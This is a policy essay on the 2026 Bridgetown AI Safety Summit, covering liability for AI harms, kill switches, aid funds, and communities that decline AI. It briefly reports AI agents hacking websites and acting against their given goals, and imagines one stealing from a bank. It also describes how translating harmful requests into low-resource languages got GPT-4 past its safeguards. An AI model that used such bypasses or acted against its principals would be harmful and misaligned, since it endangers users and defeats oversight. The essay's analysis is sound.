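The United Nations and Barbados convened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, with Guterres and Mottley as hosts. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that one reason for the summit was concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also said that countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape the response, and that Barbados had long argued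 this.

At the end, the hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. They asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, which would include:

- shared safety measures and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these measures into practice.

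Guterres wants governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also urged governments, companies, foundations and financial institutions to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

Compliance with the proposed framework is voluntary. Gill described it as "not a treaty" and "not regulation" in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Before the meeting, the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to take part. Afterwards, the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the American or Chinese government.

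Most of the framework is about not endangering others, and the support for poorer countries would help them protect themselves. Guterres didn't list compensation among its elements, so Mottley's answer about the bank is more ambitious than the framework.

### Who would pay the bank

The bank case is still hypothetical. Joseph (2026) reports in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* that in November 2026 Barbadian regulators found no measurable evidence that AI posed a risk to the island's financial system as a whole. They still wanted closer monitoring. One bank could lose a lot of money without endangering the system.

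Suppose an AI agent takes $5 million from a bank in Bridgetown and nobody can trace the money. If a criminal instructed the agent, the criminal is liable but may never be found. The bank could sue the laboratory that built the model for negligence, but it would have to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care and had left out reasonable safeguards. The laboratory would reply that the criminal caused the loss. The bank would have a stronger case if the laboratory had been running the agent itself, perhaps in a test, and nobody had told it to steal. If another company had rented the model and given the agent too much freedom, that company might be liable too.

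Barbados follows the English common law tradition, in which courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes purely financial loss. If the bank was a customer of the laboratory, their contract may also limit what it can recover. So it is reasonable to think the laboratory should pay, but current law might not require it to. A statute could impose *strict liability*, which would make developers pay for certain harms without proof that they were careless. The statute could still reduce the payment if the bank had neglected its own security.

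The bank could sue in Barbados, where the damage happened. If the laboratory had no property there, the bank would have to enforce the judgment somewhere the laboratory did have property, probably California. California courts generally recognise foreign money judgments, though not fines, and they can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. A laboratory with no office or customers in Barbados would raise that objection.

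Suing in California from the start would avoid this problem, but the laboratory might ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Barbados was a more suitable place to hear it. After a 1984 gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, for example, an American judge sent the claims against Union Carbide, an American company, to India. The 1986 ruling required the company to accept the Indian courts' authority. India had sought more than $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989.

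Barbados would have even more trouble bringing a claim against the United States. A state isn't automatically responsible for what its companies do, so Barbados would have to show that American officials had failed to take reasonable care. The United States would also have to agree to let a court hear the case, because it withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

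Treaties have addressed this problem for other dangerous activities. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. A Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada asked for.

The rules on oil spills would suit the bank even better. Under the 1992 liability convention, the owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance. Victims can sue the insurer directly in the country where the damage occurred, and other member countries must enforce the judgment. A similar treaty for AI would let the bank sue in Bridgetown and collect from an insurer in London or New York. It would work only if the countries building AI joined, and although insurers could cover a theft, they couldn't cover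 human extinction.

Without a treaty, Barbados could make payment a condition of doing business there. A laboratory that wanted to sell to Barbadian ministries and banks would have to carry insurance and accept arbitration. American courts can enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 convention that Barbados and the United States have both joined. These terms wouldn't bind a laboratory that sold nothing on the island, and a laboratory that found them too costly could leave and lose little revenue, because Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. Caribbean governments have agreed to set up a joint AI commission, and they would have more bargaining power if they all imposed the same terms. In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, went further and said he wanted companies to accept the principles of his declaration on AI safety, the Paris Call, before they could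 enter markets.

If all this fails, Barbadians will pay for the damage themselves. The day after the summit, their parliament debated a national fund for hurricanes and other disasters, which Mottley said would also respond to cyberattacks. Employees would contribute 0.25% of their pay and employers would match it, according to The Rio Times' *Barbados Leader Defends 0.25% Disaster Levy* (2026). A waitress in Bridgetown could then help pay for a Californian laboratory's mistake. The fund is sensible because victims need money sooner than courts can provide it, but justice would require that the fund be able to recover the money from the laboratory.

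Voluntary international funds are a poor substitute. After floods in Nepal in August 2026, the UN's loss and damage fund for climate disasters set aside $20 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026). Nepal got a separate $20 million from the fund in September.

### What a cut-off could stop

Mottley wanted the power to say "that's it. No more" to be a condition of sale. This would let Barbados stop a faulty model from approving loans or reading X-rays. It wouldn't stop the agent that attacked the bank if it was running on a server in Virginia, or anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model. For those cases, Barbados would need the laboratory, or the country hosting the server, to act on its request.

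A country that buys AI also needs protection in case a foreign government orders it shut down. In July 2026 American lawmakers proposed letting their government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools that might threaten the public, according to NationNews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Such an order could protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but it could also shut down software that a Barbadian hospital was using. A fair contract would therefore include notice where possible and help with a replacement. Whichever government might order the shutdown, the hospital should practise working without the model, because otherwise Barbados's own government may be afraid to turn it off.

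### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres's main proposal for sharing benefits and building protection is a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Governments had asked him to suggest ways to finance such work, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, and he did so in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). The aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The money would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

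No one had publicly pledged money to the fund by the end of the Bridgetown summit. Berliner Zeitung notes that the closing declaration contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors. The $3 billion is a target for initial pledges, so calling this a $3 billion fund is misleading.

Even the full sum would be small beside current investment in AI.

| Money for AI | Amount | The UN target as a share of it |
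| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected spending on AI infrastructure by the biggest American AI companies, 2026 | More than $750 billion | Less than 0.4% |
| Venture capital for AI worldwide, 2025 | $258.7 billion | 1.2% |
| Infrastructure commitments at the New Delhi summit | More than $250 billion | Less than 1.2% |
| Computing credits and tools pledged to American science, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 125% |

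The World Bank's estimate of American companies' infrastructure spending works out at about $2 billion a day, so they will spend the equivalent of the UN's target roughly every day and a half. The venture capital figure comes from Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), and the New Delhi figure from Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). There is no reason to expect the sums to match, because investors, unlike donors, expect a return.

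The American pledges are a fairer comparison because they were donations. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that 11 companies promised credits and tools, not cash, to support a federal research programme. The companies didn't explain how they valued these contributions, and an hour of computing costs its owner less than the list price. Still, they promised American scientists nearly as much, on paper, as Guterres wants for the whole developing world.

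The Gates Foundation has made the largest relevant pledge by a donor, which is separate from the UN fund. It has promised $1 billion over two years, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. About $400 million each will go to health and education, and about $100 million each to farming and to data in languages that AI handles poorly.

$3 billion is less than 50 cents for each person in developing countries. It couldn't fix the shortage of electricity and schools that keeps most latecomers behind, so it would have to go to cheap things that many countries can share.

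Safety testing in local languages is a good candidate for something leading countries owe. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. In a Gates Foundation example cited by Khaleej Times, leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. A nurse who dictated a dose in Yoruba would run a serious risk of having it transcribed wrongly.

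Weak safeguards in one language also endanger people who don't speak it. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since, but anyone can still use a translation program to look for similar gaps. Paying Zulu speakers to find those gaps first would protect people in Chicago as well as Durban, so builder countries have a selfish reason to fund it too. The UN already has a network of 27 centres of excellence that could do some of the work, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

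Shared computing is harder to get right. People at the summit proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on. A pool makes sense because a university might need 100 chips for a month and then none until its next project. But somebody would also need chips to build a dangerous model.

### Sharing benefits without spreading dangerous models

An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a $3 billion fund could buy 96,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Nobody proposes spending the whole fund this way, but an equal split among 100 countries would give each 960 chips, enough to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft ban in under two weeks. Five regional pools of about 19,000 chips each would be easier to inspect than 100 national ones, but each could exceed the limit in less than a day, so the pools would need staff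 who know what every large user is training.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, faced the same conflict in his message to the summit. He acknowledged that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he also wanted it to spread more quickly in the Global South. Microsoft presumably has a commercial interest in selling AI there.

Sharing technology can go wrong, as it did with nuclear energy. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in the nuclear device it tested in 1974. AI developers can often share what their systems produce without sharing the systems themselves.

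| What builders share | How easily dangerous capability spreads | What the recipient depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's weights | Very easily, since nobody can recall copies | Its own chips and engineers |
| Time on shared chips | Fairly easily, unless somebody checks how people use them | Whoever runs the pool |
| A service such as a medical assistant | Less easily, since the provider can watch for misuse | The provider and an internet connection |
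| Medicines or seeds | Hardly at all | Suppliers and prices |
| Income | Only if someone spends it on dangerous AI | The payer keeping its promise |

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, already uses a service of this kind and has benefited from it without holding any model weights. *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa's Development Challenges* (Ezeobi, 2026) describes a case in which the clinics' assistant flagged a four-month-old baby's fast heartbeat and breathing, and further tests revealed a congenital heart defect. One case is weak evidence, but Robert Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to Penda clinics in 2025 and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the assistant, though no clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study and had an interest in the result.

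Sharing AI services doesn't remove all the danger, since the hackers who stole Mexico's taxpayer records used one. Medicines are safer to share, but rich countries might keep them for themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the international vaccine programme COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply.

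Income gives recipients the most choice. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, in which AI companies would promise to give away a growing share of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs a company little today, because it owes little unless it becomes enormously profitable. But the promise may be hard to enforce, because a company that owed a lot would be rich enough to fight any court and powerful enough to influence governments.

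Sharing services, medicines and income resolves most of the conflict over the benefits of AI, but not the conflict over power. A country that receives medicines and money still can't influence a builder that has the only superintelligence, or make it continue the payments. Giving every country a superintelligence would be a bad solution because it would multiply the chances of a mistake. It would be better to hold builders to the same limits as everyone else. If a model is too dangerous for a careful laboratory in Nairobi to use, its builder should have to explain why it is safe to use in San Francisco.

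### Whether help creates dependence

Mottley herself has called for countries to develop AI locally to protect their sovereignty, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. But Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, denies in Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit* that sovereignty in the AI age means being able to recreate today's technologies. Although his government wants its partners to buy American technology, he has a point. Barbados doesn't make its own aircraft or most of its medicines, and few people think this makes it less independent.

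Dependence is dangerous when a country has only one supplier or forgets how to manage without the technology. There is some evidence of such forgetting. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics became worse at finding growths in the bowel without AI after they had begun using it, detecting at least one in 22% of unassisted examinations, down from 28%. Other changes during those months may have contributed to the decline. A similar decline would matter more in a country whose supplier could suddenly disappear.

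These are reasons to help differently, not to withhold help. A country that couldn't afford any AI would be independent only because it had no AI to lose. A donor can pay for training and for records that work with several companies' software, and a clinic can keep a modest open-weight model as a backup.

### Whether developers owe anything for gains they produced

Another objection is that people in Barbados or Kenya didn't build frontier AI, so its developers owe them none of the profits. This objection doesn't affect three of the duties. Someone who builds a car alone still has to drive carefully, pay for any damage they cause and warn people if the brakes fail.

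A serious objection to sharing the benefits of AI is that they belong to the developers who produced them. A common reply is that developers didn't produce the gains alone, because they trained their models on the writing of millions of people and drew on publicly funded research. That may justify paying some of those people, but it is an awkward argument for helping the poorest. Khaleej Times reports that more than 90% of the data used to train early large language models came from English-language sources. Dividing the gains by contribution would therefore give American bloggers a much larger share than Yoruba farmers.

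Risk is a better basis for the Yoruba farmer's claim to a share of the gains. If developers of superintelligence put her in danger and kept all the gains, they would fail Hansson's test, because the system wouldn't work to her advantage. Her claim holds whether or not she contributed to the training data. Even a generous share wouldn't make an excessive risk acceptable. A company that imposes no serious risk on her, such as one that makes a safe translation app, wouldn't owe her a share on this basis.

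## Whether a community may decline advanced technology

Some people would turn down a share of AI's benefits if developers offered it. Most Amish families would have no use for an AI tutor, and nobody can safely ask the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, what they want.

A community that declines AI might be refusing to use it, to help govern it, or to live with the effects of other people's AI. A government can allow the first refusal by leaving the community alone. People disagree about whether anyone should be excused from helping to govern AI, for example by paying taxes for safety work or admitting inspectors. It may be impossible to shield a community from the effects of other people's AI, because building superintelligence would affect people whatever they choose.

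### What the Amish decide, and for whom

About 400,000 Amish people live in North America. Each congregation follows an *Ordnung*, or rule of life, and members consider whether a new technology would fit or undermine it. Brian Boyd mentions roller skates, compressed air and power tools as examples in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). Congregations reach different decisions. Many keep their homes off the electricity grid but run workshop tools on compressed air, and many forbid owning a car but allow riding in a neighbour's.

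The Amish decline some advanced technology while depending on the society around them. They sell furniture and milk to outsiders, go to ordinary hospitals, and rely on public roads and courts. Refusing tractors also didn't protect them from high farmland prices, which have pushed many of them into carpentry and other small businesses.

The best-known conflict between the Amish and the state was about school. Wisconsin required children to attend until they were 16, but three Amish fathers in New Glarus withdrew their children after eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed high school threatened their way of life. A county court fined each father $5. In 1972 the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers by six votes to one, according to MTSU's legal encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had a strong interest in universal schooling,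 but held that it didn't override every other interest.

Burger based the ruling on the religious beliefs of the Amish and their long record of supporting themselves. He doubted that many other groups could make the same case, so the ruling doesn't establish a general right to refuse modern life. Someone who rejected society for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, wouldn't qualify. *Yoder* would therefore give little legal protection to a secular village that refused AI because its people disliked it.

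Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the court had considered only the parents and the state. He agreed with the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, but not for Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, who hadn't. "It is the student's judgment, not his parents', that is essential," he wrote, as quoted by the website Oyez Oyez Oh Yay. Three other justices explicitly disagreed.

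I think Douglas was right that the children had interests of their own, although asking a 15-year-old in court whether she agrees with her father is a poor way to find out what she wants. The Amish method is better in one respect, because they baptise only people old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties. More than four in five join the church, though some may stay because it is hard to leave with eight years of schooling when nearly everyone they know is Amish.

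Transformative AI could make leaving harder still. In 1972 a young man who left could probably find work on a building site or in a factory, but those jobs may not exist in a transformed economy. But a good AI tutor could help someone who leaves catch up much faster than a night school could. A real right to leave would include honest information about life outside, a chance to study and enough money for the first few months. The government could provide all of these without making anyone who stays use AI. The community would still lose some of its children to the outside world.

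### The people who can't be asked

Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counted 196 uncontacted peoples in ten countries in 2025. The Sentinelese are among the best known. Outsiders don't know what the Sentinelese call themselves, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe*.

A 1956 Indian regulation protects the aboriginal tribes of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and bars outsiders from entering their reserves without a permit, officials told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The Sentinelese reserve covers all of North Sentinel Island and the sea within five kilometres of it. NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* quotes a minister who described the government's approach as "eyes-on and hands-off". M. Sasikumar, a government anthropologist who helped draft a policy for the island,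 supported this approach in an interview with The Hindu.

Officials take this so seriously that they have trouble counting the islanders. The government estimates that there are 50, while Boursorama's *Inde* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 150. For the 2027 census, officials have considered detecting people's body heat from a distance, according to The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025). In December 2026, the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi still described the count as a challenge ahead for the government.

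Disease is the main reason for keeping away, since even a friendly attempt to consult the North Sentinel islanders could kill them. Survival International says that diseases brought by outsiders helped reduce the population of the Great Andamanese peoples, who lived on nearby islands, by as much as 99%. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from North Sentinel to Port Blair. All six fell ill and the couple died, so he sent the children back with presents.

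The Sentinelese have made it fairly clear that they don't want visitors. An islander aimed an arrow at a helicopter that came to check on them after the 2004 tsunami, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. But they haven't refused medicine or AI, since they can't refuse things they have never heard of.

Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in official visits to North Sentinel Island between 1986 and 2004, thinks isolation is no longer workable. Police arrested two fishermen near the island in February 2026. A year earlier, an American seeking YouTube fame landed for five minutes with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. Justin wants carefully regulated meetings so that somebody can warn the islanders about intruders. Survival International replies that the islanders don't want contact.

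The intruders are a reason to improve patrols before considering contact. The American served 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $160, which may not discourage the next intruder. Justin's warning would require a common language, and learning one would take many visits, each with some risk of infection. But if patrols kept failing, people who had taken no medical precautions would reach the islanders anyway, and Justin's proposal might then be safer.

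### A duty to make contact

Brian Wong, while a student at Oxford, argued that outsiders sometimes have a duty to contact uncontacted peoples. He starts from Peter Singer's principle that we should prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything comparably important. He doesn't want to assume that uncontacted peoples live badly, so he adds a duty to provide certain goods that people have strong claims to even if their lives are tolerable without them.

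Wong gives the example of Sam, who finishes primary school and leads a reasonably fulfilling life as a manual worker. Sam doesn't need rescuing, but society should offer him a high school place if it would cost very little. Vernon Yutzy was in a similar position, except that his father had turned the place down for him. For uncontacted peoples, the equivalents of the high school place include longer lives, modern healthcare and a wider choice of what to do.

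Wong sets three conditions. First, the benefits must outweigh what people would lose, including their self-government and culture. Second, it must be true that an all-knowing adviser who respected the values they held before contact would advise them to accept it. Wong prefers this test to asking people afterwards, because they may come to approve of whatever has happened to them. Third, whoever makes contact must have good evidence about what would benefit them and what would happen.

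A reader named Ben pointed out a problem with the imaginary adviser. If Ben were careless with money, an all-knowing adviser would tell him to let Wong manage it, but that wouldn't entitle Wong to take the money. Wong called the objection very fair, and had already conceded that sovereignty could easily block the duty. His argument therefore gives outsiders a reason to consider contact but doesn't permit them to land. On North Sentinel, the condition about evidence is far from met, because nobody can predict what a visit would do.

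The neighbouring Jarawa show how contact can begin on a people's own terms. Some started leaving their reserve, and a few sought medical help. Officials told the Lok Sabha that a 2004 policy allowed only minimal intervention, but that hospitals and clinics had set aside wards for Jarawa patients. Providing these wards fits Wong's concern for health without forcing anyone to accept treatment, but it doesn't help a sick child on North Sentinel whose family doesn't know they exist.

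### Whether consent amounts to a veto

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, by 144 votes to four. India voted in favour. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted against but later endorsed it. The declaration relies on *free, prior and informed consent*, which means people must be able to agree or refuse without pressure, before the decision is made, and with a proper understanding of what it involves.

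What a government must do depends on its plans.

| Article | What the government wants to do | What the declaration requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Relocate a people from its land | Consent |
| 29 | Store or dump hazardous materials there | Consent |
| 19 | Adopt a law or policy that may affect a people | Consultation in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
| 32 | Approve a project affecting its land or resources | Consultation in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |

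On relocation and hazardous waste, the declaration therefore comes close to giving indigenous peoples a veto. Its wording on laws and projects is weaker, and people have argued about it ever since. When the United States endorsed the declaration in 2010, it said it understood consent to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, had taken a middle position in 2009. He denied that indigenous peoples had a general veto, but saw a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent when a measure would significantly and directly affect their lives or territories.

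The declaration isn't a treaty, but courts can reach similar results on other legal grounds. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

Uncontacted peoples can't take part in a consultation, but governments shouldn't treat their silence as agreement. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has taken the view that a people's decision to remain isolated counts against consent. India is building a port, an airport and housing on Great Nicobar, where the Shompen live, some of them in voluntary isolation. Manish Chandi, who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says in Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that the project overlaps their homes and foraging grounds without their consent.

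In a similar dispute on the Indian mainland, forest dwellers' organisations accuse the government of abandoning village assemblies' right to consent before it turns forest over to other uses (Nitnaware, *Campaign for Survival and Dignity condemns tribal ministry's latest stand*).

These rules would readily apply to a data centre on indigenous land. They fit a model trained in California much less well, even if it might endanger every indigenous people on Earth, because the declaration mainly sets out how governments should treat peoples within their own borders. Giving communities a veto over distant risks would bring back the Paralysis Problem. Uncontacted peoples, like the villagers who have never heard of superintelligence, therefore have a stronger claim to protection than to a veto.

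### A right to an ordinary life

Even if superintelligence stayed under human control and offered everyone centuries of healthy life, some people might still want to grow old in an ordinary body, in a familiar place. One proposal is that they would have a moral, rather than legal, "Right to Normalcy". The same right would make it wrong to drop smartphones on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have resisted contact with outsiders.

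"Normal" is hard to define. Economic growth of 2% a year is normal, but 300 years of it would make the economy about 380 times as large and life very different from today's. A right to normality also could not oblige everyone else to stop changing. One suggested compromise is to keep Earth for ordinary life and let people who want stranger lives pursue them in distant parts of space. That might satisfy someone who wants to live in a quiet village, but perhaps not if they want their grandchildren to live there too.

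Critics reply that rights belong to individuals, not cultures. On this view, "Sentinelese culture" has no interest in surviving apart from the interests of the people who live in it, and each islander should ideally make an informed choice about how to live. But some ways of life can't be sustained alone. A language needs other speakers, and an Amish farmer needs neighbours to help raise a barn. If half of his neighbours leave, he loses something valuable, but he has no right to make them stay for his benefit.

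Even one smartphone on North Sentinel could change life for people who never touched it, so ignoring the gift wouldn't make it harmless. Boyd notes that parents find it easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends don't have one.

The individualist reply is most persuasive for children. A child born on North Sentinel Island may long to see the outside world, but she has no safe way to leave and no idea what she would find. We can't settle the matter by asking what she would want if fully informed, because the answer depends on her age. A newborn has no attachment to the island and would presumably do better with modern medicine and more choices. The same person at 40 might want to stay with her family. An outsider who always acted on the newborn's interests would take every child from the island, which the adults would rightly regard as an atrocity.

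Declining advanced technology could mean giving up a very long life. Bostrom estimates 1,400 years, and losing that would make two missed years of high school look trivial. People may be unable to properly grasp a choice between 80 years and many centuries, and may refuse because their culture taught them that death gives life meaning. These concerns are a reason to explain the offer well, but they don't justify forcing treatment on an adult who understands it and still refuses.

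Parents have less freedom to refuse for their children. In 2013, after an Amish couple in Ohio stopped chemotherapy for their ten-year-old daughter, an appeals court allowed a guardian to make her medical decisions. The family left home to avoid the treatment, and the guardian eventually gave up.

A treatment for ageing would usually be less urgent than one for childhood cancer. If the ageing treatment worked as well when started at 20 as at 10, a child could wait until she was old enough to decide for herself and lose almost nothing. The offer should also stay open, so that someone who refused at 20 could accept at 50. Delaying the decision and keeping the offer open would remove much of the conflict between respecting a community and protecting its children, provided the children learned that the treatment existed.

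### Choosing tools together

Boyd wants other communities to decide about AI as deliberately as the Amish do. He takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means cultures' choices about which technologies to adopt. Boyd argues that companies that claim to serve all humanity can't know what a good life means to a particular religious or cultural tradition, and that isolated individuals are too weak to resist a technology that everyone around them uses. He therefore thinks families, congregations and local schools should decide what they want before they choose their tools.

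A community that declines some advanced technology need not refuse AI altogether. Boyd suggests building several systems, each based on one tradition, such as an Orthodox Jewish AI and a classical liberal one. These communities might still depend on a distant company for the underlying model, and that company would have a lot of influence over what they choose because it would control the options.

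Boyd's approach suits classrooms and homes much better than it suits superintelligence. He complains that Yudkowsky's demand to shut down dangerous AI development for everyone's sake distracts Boyd's community from what it wants and can do. But if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a congregation that chose its tools wisely would die along with everyone else. Boyd himself wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so he accepts that some choices can't be left to each community.

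Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about communities that decline advanced technology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he warns of an "opt-out problem", in which the people least able to make good decisions might refuse technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further behind and become an underclass. He thinks coercing them would be wrong, and hopes that better public understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI, will persuade them. He also expects the problem to fade, because most people eventually adopt new technologies when they can choose for themselves.

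The Amish are an exception to that pattern, having more than doubled in number since 2000. They also show why refusal shouldn't be treated as a sign of poor judgement. If turning down AI proved that people couldn't think clearly, no refusal would ever be valid. It would be fairer to check whether people understand what they are turning down.

Communities expected to decline a technology sometimes accept it, or change their minds when the facts change. In 2014 a measles outbreak in Ohio infected 383 people, nearly all of them Amish and most of them unvaccinated. Health workers offered free vaccinations and gave more than 10,000 people a dose. This supports the preference for persuasion in Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace". But Amodei has a commercial interest in people adopting AI, and some of his hopes would leave communities no choice. The same essay suggests wiping out disease-carrying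 mosquitoes with gene drives, which would need only one or a few central actions, so a village that objected could not opt out.

### What abstainers owe

The Sentinelese owe nothing to a common effort on AI safety, because they don't know about the danger and couldn't do anything to reduce it. The Amish are a harder case, since they know about the wider world, benefit from its laws and have money.

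American law has faced similar questions about what the Amish owe. Many Amish object to Social Security because they believe their community should look after its own old people. Congress exempted self-employed Amish in 1965, but in *United States v. Lee* (1982) the Supreme Court unanimously required an Amish employer to pay the tax for his workers. The justices reasoned that the tax system couldn't function if people could opt out whenever it conflicted with their beliefs. Congress later widened the exemption anyway, which was affordable because the group was small and looked after its own members.

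An exemption from a rule against building superintelligence is much harder to justify than an exemption from a pension scheme, because no community can look after its own members if superintelligence escapes human control. The Amish would hardly want such an exemption, since they already restrain themselves more than any proposed ban would require. For the same reason, others can demand little of them under the fair-play principle. They would owe more if they profited from the danger, for instance if an Amish farmer leased a field to a company whose data centre broke the rules.

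When a safety duty conflicts with a community's beliefs, the community can often perform it another way. In the Second World War, Amish conscientious objectors could work in forests and mental hospitals instead of fighting. Some of the strictest Amish groups later refused to put the orange warning triangle on their buggies, and in 1990 Minnesota's highest court let them use reflective tape and a lantern instead. They still had to make their buggies visible to drivers. Similarly, a community that objected to reporting through a computer could let an inspector visit and fill in the form.

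Many Amish don't vote, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to whatever the voters choose. In the 1960s Amish leaders set up a committee to negotiate with federal officials about conscription. A similar committee could explain what the Amish need from a law on AI without anyone joining a party or standing for office.

### Protection that nobody requested

Indian patrol boats protect the Sentinelese, although the islanders never asked for them. Few people object, because the boats restrict outsiders and leave the islanders free to live as they like. Keeping superintelligence under control would protect them in the same way, without anyone having to land on their island.

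The conflict arises when protection requires contact. Suppose criminals used AI to design a virus, the virus reached a neighbouring island, and a vaccine could save the Sentinelese if medical teams landed. Wong's duty to provide longer lives would be a weak reason to go, since the islanders didn't ask for longer lives. Saving them from a virus that outsiders had made would be a much stronger reason, because people who release a danger can't excuse themselves by saying that its victims prefer to be left alone.

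Even so, the teams might bring other infections or have to use force against frightened people. Landing would make sense only if the virus was very likely to reach the island and very likely to kill, and if stopping every boat couldn't keep it out. By then outsiders would already have failed the islanders, and the teams would wrong them whether they landed or stayed away.

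## How countries with unequal stakes and power could decide together

The Sentinelese have no delegate at the United Nations. India votes for them and for more than 1.4 billion other people, but its vote in the General Assembly counts the same as that of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. A superintelligence that escaped human control could kill people in both countries, but neither could easily stop the United States or China from building one. To decide together about superintelligence, countries would first have to agree on how much weight each of them should get.

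### One motion under six rules

Suppose governments vote on a motion that nobody may train a model above a certain size until international inspectors approve it. The United States and China vote no, and the other 191 UN members vote yes.

| Voting rule | Weight of the United States and China together | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote for each UN member | 1% | Passes by 191 to 2 |
| Votes by population | 21% | Passes with 79% |
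| Votes by exposure to harm | 21% if the harm is extinction | Passes with 79% |
| Votes by compute | About 90% | Fails with 10% |
| Unanimity | A veto each | Fails |
| A small club that others join | Whatever the founders agree | Fails if either builder is a founder with a veto |

The UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These figures leave out smaller clusters and any that their owners keep secret.

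Giving each state one vote treats governments equally, but it gives people in small countries more say than people in large ones. The 97 least populous UN members have a majority of the votes but less than 4% of the world's population. Weighting votes by population corrects this but shifts power to a few large countries. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil contain just over half of humanity, so together they could outvote the other 186 members, while Barbados would have about 0.003% of the votes.

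Allocating votes by exposure to harm would come closest to the all-affected principle. Everyone is exposed to extinction, so for that danger the rule gives the same result as allocating votes by population. For lesser dangers, somebody has to define exposure. On cyberattacks, the United States would get very few votes if they went to the countries with the weakest defences, but a great many if they went to those with the most data to steal. Governments would fight over the definition because it would probably determine who won the vote.

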